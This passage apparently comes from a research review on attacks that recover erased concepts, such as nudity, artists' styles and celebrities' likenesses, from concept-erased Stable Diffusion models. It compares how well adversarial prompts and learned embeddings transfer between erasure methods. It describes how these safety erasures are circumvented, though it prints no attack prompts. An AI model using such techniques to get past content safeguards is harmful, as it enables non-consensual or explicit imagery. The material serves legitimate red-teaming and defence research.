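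The transfer results also suggest that a direct search can understate how easily SLD fails. With the filter on, P4D-N succeeded on 25.67% of the prompts it tried on SLD-Max, while 94.90% of the prompts that had already worked on ESD also worked on SLD-Max. These percentages have different denominators, so the difference between them doesn't measure the filter's effect. But a low success rate in a direct search doesn't mean that SLD-Max will resist prompts found on other models.

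All the guidance-based source sets in the transfer tables come from searches with the filter off. Without its filter, SLD is the original model, so P4D's loss compares two predictions from the same network, and the search looks for new text that has the same effect as the original prompt. Its gradients contain no information about how to get past SLD. The researchers select for this only afterward, when they test the prompts with the filter on and keep those that work. A search on ESD is different because its gradients pass through the altered weights.

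### Why ESD's prompts transfer better than SLD's

One likely reason is that SLD is an easier target, at least for the prompts that started on ESD. P4D's filter kept only starting prompts that produced nudity on the original model but not on the erased one, which left 361 for ESD, 204 for SLD-Max and 112 for SLD-Strong. If the original model gave the same results each time, SLD-Max must have produced nudity from at least 157 of ESD's 361 prompts without any attack, and SLD-Strong from at least 249.

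Without an attack, therefore, at least 43% of ESD's starting prompts got past SLD-Max and at least 69% got past SLD-Strong. There is no such minimum for SLD-Max's 204 starting prompts on ESD, which may have blocked all of them. The effect matters most for P4D-K, which keeps the original wording. At least 67 of its 179 successful ESD prompts came from starting prompts that SLD-Strong had failed to block, so the search may not account for all of the 93.85% transfer rate.

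Random text also produced nudity more often from the guidance-based SLD models than from the fine-tuned ESD model. With sixteen random tokens as the prompt, the rate was 8.21% for SLD-Max and 10.55% for SLD-Strong, compared with 0.95% for ESD. When Chin and colleagues inserted random tokens into the original prompts instead, the rates were about 23% for both SLD models and 14% for ESD.

Another possibility is that ESD's prompts express the concept more strongly because they had to work on a stricter model. If so, they should also do better than SLD's prompts on a third model, and they did. On the negative-prompt model, P4D-N prompts succeeded 62.24% of the time when they came from ESD, 31.11% when they came from SLD-Max and 17.54% when they came from SLD-Strong. ESD's prompts also worked more often on the unerased model.

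That comparison still doesn't isolate the strength of the prompts. The three sets began with different starting prompts, and by the same counting argument, the negative-prompt model failed to block at least 152 of ESD's 361. The search for ESD's prompts also used gradients through erased weights, whereas the SLD searches used the original weights, so SLD's prompts may fail on ESD because their search never involved an altered denoiser. Separating these explanations would require a common set of starting prompts and a transfer test of SLD prompts found with the filter on.

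Results for the negative-prompt model are also harder to interpret because it runs on Stable Diffusion 2.0, while ESD and SLD run on version 1.4. A failed transfer could be due to the negative prompt or to the different base model, which was trained on filtered images. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that the base model matters. When they reused P4D prompts found on ESD, 83.80% worked on FMN, which is built on version 1.4, and 40.84% worked on version 2.0. This comparison is rough because FMN produced nudity from 88% of the same starting prompts without any attack.

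A shared base model doesn't guarantee better transfer, however. P4D-N prompts from the negative-prompt model worked on ESD 41.27% of the time, about twice the rate for prompts from SLD, which shares ESD's base model. The difference was much smaller with P4D-K. Prompts that produce nudity from version 2.0 may have to express it more strongly, but the experiment can't test this because it compares fine-tuning and guidance on the same base model only for ESD and SLD.

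### Prompts that defeat all four models

Chin and colleagues also pooled the prompts found on the four models, removed repeats and tested the whole collection on each model. Of the 405 P4D-N prompts, 37.28% worked on all four models, as did 31.93% of the 384 P4D-K prompts. The researchers call these universal prompts and later tried some of them on online image services.

The percentages correspond to about 151 universal prompts for P4D-N and 121 for P4D-K. The P4D-K results fit a total of 379 prompts better than the stated 384, but using 384 would lower the universal share by less than half a percentage point. For P4D-N, the pooled success rates were 61.23% on ESD, 89.14% on SLD-Max, 90.37% on SLD-Strong and 54.81% on the negative-prompt model. Adding up the counts in the transfer table and dropping one repeated prompt gives the same rates, so the universal share is the only new result from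 the pooled P4D-N test.

That share depends heavily on how many prompts each model contributed. ESD supplied 48% of the P4D-N prompts (196 of 406, before the repeat was dropped) and 47% of the P4D-K prompts. A prompt from SLD-Max can be universal only if it also works on ESD, so at most 16 of SLD-Max's 90 P4D-N prompts qualify. By the same reasoning, at most 10 prompts from SLD-Strong and 26 from the negative-prompt model qualify. ESD must therefore have supplied at least 99 of the 151 universal prompts.

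If every source model had carried equal weight, the share of universal prompts, those that defeat all four models, would have been between 25% and 32% for P4D-N, compared with the reported 37.28%. For P4D-K, it would have been between 20% and 30%. The 37.28% figure isn't typical of any one model's prompts. At least half of ESD's P4D-N prompts were universal, compared with at most 18% of SLD-Max's.

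A later test suggests that even universal prompts don't work every time. *SAFREE* (2024), which introduces another guidance-based method, reports that P4D prompts succeeded on 74.2% of attempts with SLD-Max, 86.1% with SLD-Strong and 75.0% with ESD. The SLD percentages are consistent with a set of 151 prompts, which is also the inferred number of universal P4D-N prompts that Chin and colleagues released as part of a dataset. If this is the same set, every prompt in it had previously worked on all three models.

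Differences in the detector, the generation settings or the number of images per prompt could explain the lower rates. The ESD result doesn't fit 151 prompts, so it may come from a separate run. In this replay, SLD-Max and ESD had almost the same success rate because the set contains only prompts that had already worked on both. The replay therefore tests whether the earlier successes can be repeated and provides little evidence about the asymmetry.

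### A later test on a single base model

In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, the asymmetry largely disappeared for nudity and reversed for violence. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced ICER, which uses a language model to rewrite prompts as fluent text and learns from earlier attempts. ICER needs only the images the erased model returns, so the safety guidance can stay on throughout the search. Every erased model tested used Stable Diffusion v1.4.

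ICER also matched its starting prompts better than P4D did, using the same 466 nudity prompts and 216 violence prompts for every model. Its description suggests that a prompt qualified only if all six erased models in the study blocked it, which would keep the success rate without an attack close to zero for every source and target. P4D had no such control on its targets.

| Test | ESD to SLD-Max | SLD-Max to ESD |
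|---|---|---|
| P4D-N, nudity | 94.90% | 17.78% |
| P4D-K, nudity | 91.06% | 32.56% |
| ICER, nudity | 53.67% | 45.76% |
| ICER, violence | 40.99% | 58.91% |

ICER's percentages are consistent with source sets of 300 and 330 cases for nudity and 161 and 129 for violence. With those sizes, the 8-point difference for nudity is barely larger than chance would explain, but the 18-point difference for violence is clearly larger. ICER's rates aren't directly comparable with P4D's because ICER counts cases, each of which can include several attempts, and accepts a rewrite only if it produces an image similar to the one from the original prompt.

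For both concepts, prompts transferred more often to the model that was easier for ICER to defeat. Its direct search succeeded on 57.37% of nudity prompts for SLD-Max and 48.71% for ESD. For violence, it succeeded on 44.91% for SLD-Max and 61.73% for ESD. This fits both explanations, because the easier target in each pair also received its prompts from the stricter source.

Results on other models help separate the two. Chin, Chen and colleagues also tested transfer to Receler and AdvUnlearn, which combines adversarial training with a fine-tuned text encoder.

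| Source | Receler, nudity | AdvUnlearn, nudity | Receler, violence | AdvUnlearn, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 32.33% | 17.33% | 48.45% | 22.98% |
| SLD-Max | 30.61% | 21.82% | 51.94% | 22.48% |

ESD's and SLD-Max's prompts performed about equally well on these models, and chance could account for all four differences. In this test, which target is weaker for a particular concept therefore better explains the direction of the asymmetry. The advantage of ESD's prompts in the P4D experiment may have come from its starting prompts or search method.

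Chin, Chen and colleagues instead argue that overcoming a stronger safety mechanism produces more robust prompts, because AdvUnlearn's prompts were the most likely to work on all four models in the transfer test. For AdvUnlearn, 14.39% of nudity prompts and 19.51% of violence prompts did so, compared with 8% and 6.21% for ESD.

But AdvUnlearn was also the hardest target, and its own prompts already worked on it. On each of the other three models, AdvUnlearn's prompts had the lowest transfer rate of any source for both concepts. For example, 34.09% of its nudity prompts worked on ESD, compared with 45.76% of SLD-Max's. Its high universal share therefore isn't good evidence that stricter models produce stronger prompts.

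### Adding guidance to a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning and guidance may have different weaknesses, which is a reason to combine them for safety. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tests this combination on nudity and violence, and finds that negative prompts naming the unwanted content have little effect on fine-tuned models.

The formulas for ESD and SLD suggest why this might happen. SLD steers by the difference between the safety-text and empty-prompt predictions, and ESD trains the denoiser to reverse that difference for the erased concept. If the training worked perfectly and the safety text named the same concept, then

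$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\approx-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c_S)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)\right]$$

Subtracting this difference would steer the image towards the concept. Training is never this exact, but the calculation shows that SLD's guidance depends on a word-image association that ESD is designed to change.

*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* replaces the usual safety text with an embedding of the harmful concept learned from the fine-tuned model. This improved the guidance, which suggests that the model still represented the concept even though its name no longer worked as a negative prompt. For nudity, an embedding from one checkpoint also performed well on others. The paper attributes this to a part of the embedding space that fine-tuned models still share with the original,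 and proposes reusing embeddings among models with the same base.

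## Transfer to closed-form edits and to narrow concepts

P4D's transfer tests covered only one concept, nudity, and left out closed-form erasure. In *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) erased a wider range of concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.4 using UCE, which is a closed-form method, as well as ESD, FMN and CA. They then tried the same inputs on all four erased models. Their five main concepts were dogs, the English Springer spaniel, Van Gogh's style, nudity and Barack Obama's likeness. An appendix adds cars, jeeps, Marc Chagall's style and Emma Watson.

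Each of their percentages is the share of generated images in which a classifier found the concept. This isn't a transfer rate as defined earlier, because the denominator includes inputs that failed on the source model. Most of the percentages are whole numbers, which suggests 100 images per cell.

### Prompts that failed on their own source model

The main comparison for text prompts uses UnlearnDiffAtk, the search Zhang and colleagues introduced, with ESD as the source model. In the table, each arrow goes from the no-attack rate to the rate with the optimised prompts.

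| Concept | ESD (source) | UCE | FMN | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 16% → 57% | 0% → 37% | 65% → 64% | 12% → 62% |
| English Springer | 0% → 0% | 1% → 0% | 69% → 70% | 1% → 2% |
| Van Gogh | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Nudity | 10.4% → 13.5% | 0% → 0.7% | 56.0% → 75.9% | 2.2% → 3.5% |
| Barack Obama | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The dog prompts did transfer to both the closed-form UCE model and CA. FMN's rate didn't change, but it already generated dogs from most unmodified prompts.

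The search scored 0% for Van Gogh, Obama and the English Springer even on ESD, its source model, so it found no successful prompt that could have transferred. These rows therefore can't show whether a working prompt for Obama would carry over to UCE.

The nudity row is nearly as weak. ESD's rate rose by only three percentage points, and that may not be a real gain, because the two figures seem to come from different sets of prompts. The no-attack rate is consistent with 14 of 134 images, and the rate with optimised prompts is consistent with 19 of 141.

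FMN's nudity rate nevertheless rose by 20 points. Prompts optimised on UCE raised it further, to 79.4%, although they produced nudity in only 1.4% of images on UCE. This increase can't come from a weakness the search found in UCE, because the prompts hardly ever worked there. The added tokens may simply have disturbed the original prompts, as random text did when Zhang and colleagues tested it on ESD.

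Searching for prompts on a different source model didn't help recover the narrow concepts. Han and colleagues repeated the search on UCE, FMN and CA, and none of the resulting sets of prompts produced Van Gogh's style or Obama in more than 1% of images on any model.

Transfer of dog prompts depended heavily on the source. Prompts found on UCE produced dogs in 66% of ESD's images, compared with 57% for prompts found on ESD itself. Prompts found on FMN produced dogs in only 1% of UCE's images, 25% of ESD's and 14% of CA's, all close to the rates without an attack. FMN had hardly erased dogs, so a search on it had little erasure to overcome.

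The comparison also includes Ring-A-Bell, an earlier method that searches for prompts using only the text encoder, without an erased model. Its dog prompts averaged 54.0% over the four models, against 55.0% for the prompts optimised on ESD, so access to ESD's gradients added almost nothing for dogs. For nudity, Ring-A-Bell did better than the ESD prompts on ESD (31.9%) and on CA (51.1%), but scored zero on UCE.

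Word-level searches may still be able to recover narrow concepts despite these results. With the same attack, style classifier and top-one rule, Zhang and colleagues recovered Van Gogh's style from 32% of their prompts on ESD, and they had similar success with the tench. The gap may arise because Zhang and colleagues attacked each prompt separately and counted the prompts on which the attack succeeded, whereas Han and colleagues counted images. The two groups' ESD models may also have differed in strength.

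### Learned embeddings carry further, but unevenly

Han and colleagues also tried Pham and colleagues' Concept Inversion, which learns a continuous vector to stand in for an erased concept. They learned an embedding on each erased model and inserted it into the other three. In the results for Obama below, each row shows the model the embedding came from.

| Learned on | UCE | ESD | FMN | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
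| UCE | 56% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| ESD | 67% | 18% | 6% | 59% |
| FMN | 0% | 5% | 56% | 47% |
| CA | 10% | 0% | 0% | 41% |

None of the four models produced Obama without an attack, so these successes can't be cases where the model would have produced him anyway. The embedding learned on FMN worked on CA about half the time, rarely on ESD and never on UCE. The embedding learned on ESD succeeded far more often on UCE and CA than on ESD itself, and it even beat the one learned on UCE.

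The body of the paper compares embeddings from FMN and CA only. The appendix adds ESD, which was the best source overall. ESD's embeddings produced the concept in 58% of images, averaged over the nine concepts and the three models other than the source. The averages for UCE, FMN and CA were 43% or 44%.

### Is UCE harder to reach?

The next table shows how often UCE produced each concept with no attack, with prompts optimised on ESD, and with embeddings from each of the four models.

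| Concept | No attack | ESD prompts | ESD embedding | FMN embedding | CA embedding | UCE's own embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0% | 37% | 78% | 86% | 82% | 82% |
| English Springer | 1% | 0% | 41% | 12% | 24% | 51% |
| Car | 16% | 7% | 55% | 89% | 57% | 99% |
| Jeep | 4% | 24% | 81% | 0% | 73% | 99% |
| Van Gogh | 0% | 0% | 34% | 1% | 26% | 31% |
| Marc Chagall | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49% | 34% | 33.5% | 70% |
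| Nudity | 0% | 0.7% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 5.2% | 20.9% |
| Barack Obama | 0% | 0% | 67% | 0% | 10% | 56% |
| Emma Watson | 0% | 0% | 49% | 5% | 86.5% | 57.5% |

Embeddings found on fine-tuned models often worked on UCE, a closed-form edit. Averaged over all nine concepts, embeddings from the other three methods succeeded in 40% of UCE's images, compared with 39% of ESD's, 47% of FMN's and 60% of CA's. Transferring to a closed-form edit is therefore no harder in general than transferring to a fine-tuned model.

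The averages combine very different results for different concepts. For the two artists and two people, embeddings from other models succeeded in 33% of UCE's images but only 11% of ESD's. For nudity, they succeeded in 3.5% of UCE's images and 54% of ESD's. This reversal may be partly due to the choice of ESD variant. Han and colleagues used ESD-u, which does not modify cross-attention, for nudity and ESD-x for everything else.

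The UCE model could still draw nudity, although most of the inputs that worked on other models failed to make it do so. An embedding learned on UCE itself reached 20.9%, and the search that Han and colleagues propose reached 41.8% without using UCE's weights.

Individual cells are uncertain because, with 100 images, sampling error alone can move a rate near 50% by ten points in either direction. The table also reports no repeated searches, so it doesn't show how much two embeddings learned on the same model would differ. The Emma Watson row suggests they might differ a lot, since CA's embedding scored 29 points higher on UCE than UCE's own.

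A result of zero also needs careful interpretation, because a test of 100 images would miss a concept that the model produces 3% of the time in about one test in twenty. This matters even without an attack. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) studies prompts that look safe in a first test but bring the erased concept back when generation starts from different random noise.

### Why an embedding might work on one model only

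Han and colleagues explain the uneven transfer with a plot of the embeddings that restore Obama. Embeddings learned on different models mostly fall into separate clusters. The main exception is the original model, whose embeddings overlap considerably with CA's.

In Han and colleagues' explanation, gradient descent on the original model tends to settle on a nearby solution, so the embedding it learns is likely to end up close to the token embedding of the concept's name. But most erasure methods target that name, so they change the area around it most. An embedding that still works after erasure would have to lie further out, in what they call a low-density region, where fewer vectors represent the concept.

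Their ablation test gives this some support. They took embeddings learned on the original model, inserted them into the erased models and measured how strongly a classifier recognised the target person. The embeddings worked poorly on most of the erased models but restored the person in CA, which matches the overlap in the plot.

But distance between clusters can't fully explain transfer, because it is the same in both directions while transfer rates differ. ESD's embedding produced Obama in 67% of UCE's images, but UCE's embedding produced him in none of ESD's. Transfer between FMN and CA was also uneven, at 47% in one direction and zero in the other. A better explanation might be that each erased model still responds to a range of vectors, and that these ranges differ in size and partly overlap. An embedding from a small range could then fall inside a larger one, while most embeddings from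 the larger range would fall outside the smaller one.

The plot is also limited evidence. Successive steps of a single search lie close together, so each model could appear to have its own cluster just because its points came from one run. Han and colleagues don't say how many independent searches the points represent. They also don't measure density, and they present high- and low-density regions as a possibility.

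### Searching for an embedding while erasing it

The proposed remedy needs only the original model and some images of the concept. It alternates between learning an embedding that produces the concept and changing the model so that this embedding no longer does. Each round removes the embedding just found, so the next search has to find a different one.

Write $c_v$ for the text vectors of a neutral phrase, "a photo of", followed by the learned embedding $v$, and $c_0$ for those of the phrase alone. The objective is then

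$$\min_v \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_v)\|_2^2\right]$$

The minimisation over $v$ is ordinary Concept Inversion. The maximisation over the weights $\theta$ counters it by making the model predict the added noise badly whenever the embedding appears.

Maximising the error directly would damage the model's ability to draw anything. Han and colleagues therefore pick a reference prediction $\tilde\epsilon$ and use the triangle inequality:

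$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v)\|_2 \;\ge\; \|\epsilon-\tilde\epsilon\|_2 - \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v)-\tilde\epsilon\|_2$$

If the reference stays at least some distance $d$ from the true noise, pulling the model's prediction towards the reference raises the lower bound on the error. The natural reference is the original model's prediction for the neutral phrase. To avoid keeping a second copy of the model in memory, the method uses the current model's own neutral prediction and holds it constant:

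$$\min_\theta\; \|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_v)-\mathrm{sg}(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_0))\|_2^2$$

This step remaps the embedding to what the model generates for "a photo of". It closely resembles CA, with the neutral phrase as the anchor concept. The bound weakens as the gap $d$ shrinks, and the procedure does not guarantee that the neutral prediction will stay far from the true noise, so the method must be judged by its results.

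The next table compares the alternating search with the best embedding learned on a single erased model. All figures are averages over the four erased models.

| Concept | No attack | Best single-model embedding | Alternating search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 23.3% | 87.8% (FMN) | 94.5% |
| English Springer | 17.8% | 33.5% (ESD) | 42.8% |
| Car | 47.3% | 96.5% (FMN) | 97.0% |
| Jeep | 11.8% | 92.0% (ESD) | 98.5% |
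| Van Gogh | 0% | 39.0% (ESD) | 45.3% |
| Marc Chagall | 0.5% | 60.6% (FMN) | 68.3% |
| Nudity | 17.2% | 53.5% (UCE) | 64.9% |
| Barack Obama | 0% | 37.5% (ESD) | 55.5% |
| Emma Watson | 0.8% | 62.6% (CA) | 66.4% |

The alternating search had the highest average for every concept, even though each single-model average includes the model on which the embedding was learned. Leaving that model out is a fairer test of transfer. On UCE, FMN and CA, embeddings learned on ESD averaged 58% over the nine concepts, while the alternating search averaged 72%.

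Much of the alternating search's gain comes from its consistency across models. For Obama, it ranged from 32% on ESD to 81% on FMN, while every single-model embedding scored 6% or less on at least one erased model. On UCE, however, it produced Obama in 39% of images, compared with 67% for ESD's embedding.

The English Springer average overstates the search's success because it includes FMN, which produced the breed in 69% of images without an attack and in 90% with the alternating search. On the other three models, the search averaged 27%.

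### How the final embedding was chosen

Han and colleagues describe a black-box setting in which the attacker doesn't know the erasure method and can't optimise on the erased model. The search itself meets these conditions, but it returns a set of candidate embeddings, one from each training epoch. Han and colleagues say only that the transferable embedding is in this set, and they give no rule for choosing it.

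The choice matters because success on the original model wouldn't identify the right candidate. The first embeddings in the set should also work on that model, but under the method's assumptions they should fail after erasure. Someone who could generate images on the erased models could try the candidates and keep the best. The ablation test did something similar by scoring embeddings on each erased model every 200 epochs.

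If the researchers picked the final embedding this way, the attack still wouldn't need the erased models' weights, but it would need many images from them. The published rates would also be too high. If 20 candidates each had a true success rate of 40% and were tested on 100 images, the best would score about 49% by luck. Choosing a different embedding for each erased model would add more bias, because the results would no longer describe one embedding that works on all of them.

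This kind of luck can't explain the largest gaps, such as 81% against 6% for Obama on FMN. It could explain smaller ones, such as the six-point gap between the alternating search and ESD's embedding for Van Gogh. A cleaner test would fix the choice in advance, for example by always taking the last candidate, or would choose the candidate on one erased model and report results on the other three.

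### Does a narrower concept transfer less?

Han and colleagues conclude from the dog and English Springer results that narrow concepts are easier to erase and harder to restore. The alternating search averaged 94.5% for dogs and 42.8% for English Springers. But vehicles showed no such drop, with 97.0% for cars and 98.5% for jeeps.

The comparison is harder still because the two concepts were scored differently. An object detector only had to find a dog somewhere in the picture, while an image classifier had to identify the English Springer by breed. A picture of another spaniel would therefore count as a recovered dog but as a failure to recover the English Springer. A fairer test of breadth would run both detectors on the same images, to separate models that draw no dog from models that draw the wrong breed.

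Concepts of the same breadth can also behave very differently. The next table gives results for five people, using embeddings from the alternating search.

| Person | Original model | UCE | ESD | FMN | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Pitt | 98% | 90% | 97% | 81.5% | 96.5% |
| Angelina Jolie | 99.5% | 93.5% | 85% | 70.5% | 99% |
| Emma Watson | 89.5% | 56.5% | 69% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Hillary Clinton | 82.5% | 49% | 37% | 73% | 85% |
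| Tom Cruise | 84.5% | 65.5% | 28.5% | 23% | 70.5% |

The erased models produced these people from at most 3% of unmodified prompts. Recovery prompts brought back Brad Pitt almost every time on ESD but Tom Cruise in fewer than a third of images, although the two likenesses are equally narrow concepts.

The original model's results help show whether an embedding fails because it is weak or because the erasure is strong. The Monet embedding restored his style in 9% to 29% of the erased models' images, but it produced the style in only 50% of the original model's images, so part of its failure is unrelated to erasure. When the prompt named Picasso, the classifier recognised his style in only 30% of the original model's images. By that measure, the Picasso embedding's 40.5% on CA is a full recovery.

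The printed averages for artists and people are correct only if they include Van Gogh and Obama. If they do, the Van Gogh embedding scored about 68% on the original model and the Obama embedding about 61%. The averages of 45.3% and 55.5% on the erased models therefore seem to be a large part of what those embeddings could score on any model.

The effect of breadth is clearer for text prompts. Han and colleagues attribute the failures on people to a fixed vocabulary's inability to express a particular face precisely. Many words suggest a dog indirectly, such as the names of breeds, but few combinations of words pick out one face without the person's name. This explains why a search for Obama might fail even on its source model, but it doesn't help much in predicting how well a successful prompt would transfer.

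### Why P4D's transfer rates were higher

Chin and colleagues found that more than 90% of the nudity prompts P4D found on ESD also worked on SLD, whereas Han and colleagues found that nudity prompts optimised on ESD had almost no effect on UCE or CA. Much of this contrast comes from the denominators. P4D's transfer rates count only prompts that had already beaten ESD. In Han and colleagues' later test, only 19 of 141 images on ESD showed nudity, and some of those probably would have shown it without an attack.

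If each image on one model corresponds to an image from the same prompt on another, the transfer rates can be roughly corrected. The ESD prompts produced one nude image on UCE and five on CA, so at most one of the 19 successes (5%) carried over to UCE and five (26%) to CA. These rates are still far below P4D's rates for SLD, so the different denominators don't fully explain the gap.

The target models also differ in how often they failed before any attack. SLD had already failed on many of ESD's starting prompts, whereas in this test UCE produced no nudity from unmodified prompts and CA produced it in only 2.2% of images.

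The searches and detectors also differed. Han and colleagues only placed five new tokens in front of each nudity prompt. They used a NudeNet threshold of 0.6, which is stricter than P4D's, and counted single images, while P4D's evaluation allowed three attempts per prompt. These differences probably raise P4D's numbers.

The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A search that barely succeeds on ESD yields few prompts that work on UCE or CA, even if a stronger search could find more. Neither experiment tests a large set of successful nudity prompts from ESD on UCE, which would show how well such prompts transfer to a closed-form edit.

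### Direct attacks on UCE

A newer attack recovers nudity from UCE using ordinary language. In *Erased but Exploitable*, Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) introduced BEAP, in which a language model repeatedly rephrases a prompt in response to the images the erased model returns. They tested it on UCE, ESD, SPM, Receler and MACE, which adjusts the key and value projections through small added modules. All five started from Stable Diffusion v1.4.

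The test used the 200 I2P prompts with the most nudity and allowed up to 100 images per search. BEAP succeeded on an average of 97.8% of prompts over the five models, compared with 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk, which had access to each model's weights. BEAP's average implies a success rate of at least 89% on every model, including UCE. The researchers measured success with a different nudity detector from the one that guided the search, so the result doesn't depend on prompts that exploit one detector's mistakes.

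These rates show that the erased models share a weakness, but they don't measure whether prompts transfer between them. BEAP ran a new search against each erased model, using that model's images as feedback, so the prompt that recovered nudity from UCE may have been quite different from the one that worked on ESD.

BEAP changes how to read the 0.7% that Han and colleagues measured on UCE. Text prompts that recover nudity from a UCE model evidently exist, at least for the version in the newer test, and a search with access to that model's images often finds them. The earlier prompts failed because a short search on ESD didn't find the ones that work on UCE.

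Koma and colleagues also applied a stricter measure, which required the recovered image to match the starting prompt and look good. UCE's success rate was much lower on this measure. They attribute the drop mainly to UCE's poor image quality, because its images scored low even apart from the nudity test. This poor quality could also lower the measured transfer rate into UCE.

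## Recovery inputs in the original model and in later Stable Diffusion versions

Nearly all the erased models discussed so far began as Stable Diffusion v1.4. Running a recovery input on that original model can help explain why the input works. The original may already have linked the input to the concept, and the erasure left that link in place. Or the erasure may have created the link, for example by moving the concept from its name to an unrelated string. The first explanation is more likely if the input also works on the original model without further optimisation, because that model never went through the erasure.

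The test provides little information when an input is almost certain to succeed. An input that contains the concept's name, or most of a prompt that already worked on the original model, will usually succeed on that model regardless of what the erasure did.

### Text prompts on the original model

Chin and colleagues ran P4D's newly composed prompts on the unerased model. Prompts found on ESD succeeded 81.12% of the time (consistent with 159 of 196), and prompts found on SLD-Strong succeeded 47.37% of the time (consistent with 27 of 57). P4D's loss scores a prompt only by its effect on the erased model, and these prompts keep none of the original wording, so the ESD result is fairly good evidence that most of the prompts rely on associations the model had before erasure.

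SLD-Strong changes no weights, so its 57 prompts can't depend on associations the original model lacks. More than half of them still failed on the original. Some may succeed only with certain starting noise, and SLD's safety correction may sometimes push an image in an unintended direction. The 19% of ESD's prompts that failed on the original may have failed for similar reasons, so they don't prove that ESD created new associations.

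Zhang and colleagues report a higher rate for UnlearnDiffAtk. After a search on ESD, 90.27% of prompts produced nudity on the original v1.4. That percentage matches 102 of the 113 prompts that ESD had blocked without an attack. The search succeeded on only 79 of the 113 on ESD itself, so at least 23 prompts worked on the original model after failing on the erased one. UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the whole starting prompt, and v1.4 may be responding to that prompt rather than to the added tokens. The 90.27% is therefore mainly evidence that the added tokens rarely stop a prompt from working.

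### Learned embeddings on the original model

A learned embedding replaces the concept's name, so the surrounding words are less likely to explain why it works on the original model. Pham and colleagues learned embeddings for Van Gogh's style on erased models and inserted them into Stable Diffusion v1.4, which then produced images in his style. They show examples but give no success rate.

The original model probably responds to these embeddings because many embeddings led to Van Gogh's style from the start, and erasure blocked only those close to his name. The paper instead takes this response as further evidence that erasure merely remaps a concept to new embeddings. But if erasure had moved Van Gogh's style to new embeddings, the original model would have no reason to produce his style from them.

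*The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, which first appeared in 2025 and was last revised in October 2026, measures how often embeddings work on the original model. Its attack, SubAttack, builds each embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of ordinary tokens:

$$v_{\mathrm{att}}=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=g_\Theta(v_i)\ge 0$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $g_\Theta$ is a small network that turns the 768 numbers in that embedding into a single weight. The search adjusts $g_\Theta$ to lower the erased model's denoising error on 100 images of the concept, all of which v1.4 generated. It then removes the direction it has found from every token embedding and starts again:

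$$v_i \leftarrow v_i-\frac{v_{\mathrm{att}}^T v_i}{\|v_{\mathrm{att}}\|^2}\,v_{\mathrm{att}}$$

Each new embedding is therefore at right angles to the earlier ones. SubAttack normally learns five, and the attack counts as a success if any of them produces the concept.

The next table shows results for four erased models, including SPM. The number before each arrow is the success rate on the model where SubAttack learned the embeddings, and the number after it is the rate on the original v1.4.

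| Learned on | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 97.6% → 97.4% | 81.0% → 86.0% | 91.3% → 87.2% |
| FMN | 100% → 97.8% | 96.3% → 84.0% | 97.8% → 92.6% |
| UCE | 81.7% → 95.9% | 98.3% → 88.4% | 82.7% → 85.6% |
| SPM | 74.9% → 86.1% | 82.8% → 93.1% | 84.9% → 84.3% |

The embeddings averaged 90% on the original model and 89% on the models that SubAttack had searched. The paper concludes that erased models inherit these associations from the original. The results fit that conclusion, but the test lacks a control. All the prompts produced the concept on v1.4 when they included its name, and their other words may still suggest the concept after an embedding replaces the name. Running the same prompts with a random embedding would show how much those other words contribute.

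The tokens with the largest weights suggest what the embeddings rely on. For churches, the ESD and UCE embeddings give large weights to religious names and words such as "abbey". For garbage trucks, the ESD embeddings give large weights to "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill", although the ESD model produced a garbage truck from only 4% of unmodified prompts. The Van Gogh embeddings tend to include parts of his name, so they unsurprisingly work on the original model. The church embeddings from ESD and UCE are more informative because they rely mainly on related words.

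These word lists should be read with some caution. By default, SubAttack uses only the 5,000 tokens most similar to the concept, so related words are likely to rank highest even if the erased model retains little. With the full vocabulary, its success rate on ESD for nudity fell from 97.56% to 28.33%, which the paper attributes to a harder optimisation problem. Also, in the first church embedding on ESD, 90% of the total squared weight is spread over 547 tokens, so a handful of readable words can't explain the whole effect.

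### SubAttack between erased models

*The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* also tests SubAttack's embeddings on other erased models. Each arrow in this table goes from the target model's rate without an attack to its rate with the transferred embeddings.

| Source and target | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD to FMN | 90.0% → 96.9% | 21.6% → 72.7% | 51.6% → 92.9% |
| ESD to UCE | 23.0% → 77.0% | 71.4% → 88.9% | 6.6% → 83.8% |
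| ESD to SPM | 22.6% → 80.4% | 43.8% → 86.9% | 43.8% → 92.0% |
| FMN to UCE | 23.0% → 72.0% | 71.4% → 91.1% | 6.6% → 79.3% |
| SPM to UCE | 23.0% → 86.1% | 71.4% → 80.6% | 6.6% → 68.3% |
| UCE to ESD | 18.8% → 81.3% | 5.8% → 48.6% | 9.3% → 42.4% |
| UCE to FMN | 90.0% → 93.4% | 21.6% → 62.6% | 51.6% → 78.8% |

These rates include prompts that failed on the source model. The gains also overstate the effect of the embeddings, because each prompt gets five attempts with SubAttack and only one without an attack. If unmodified prompts also had five independent attempts, UCE's no-attack rate for nudity could rise from 23% to as much as 73%, close to the 77% reached with embeddings from ESD. The real figure would probably be lower, since some prompts are much more likely to succeed than others.

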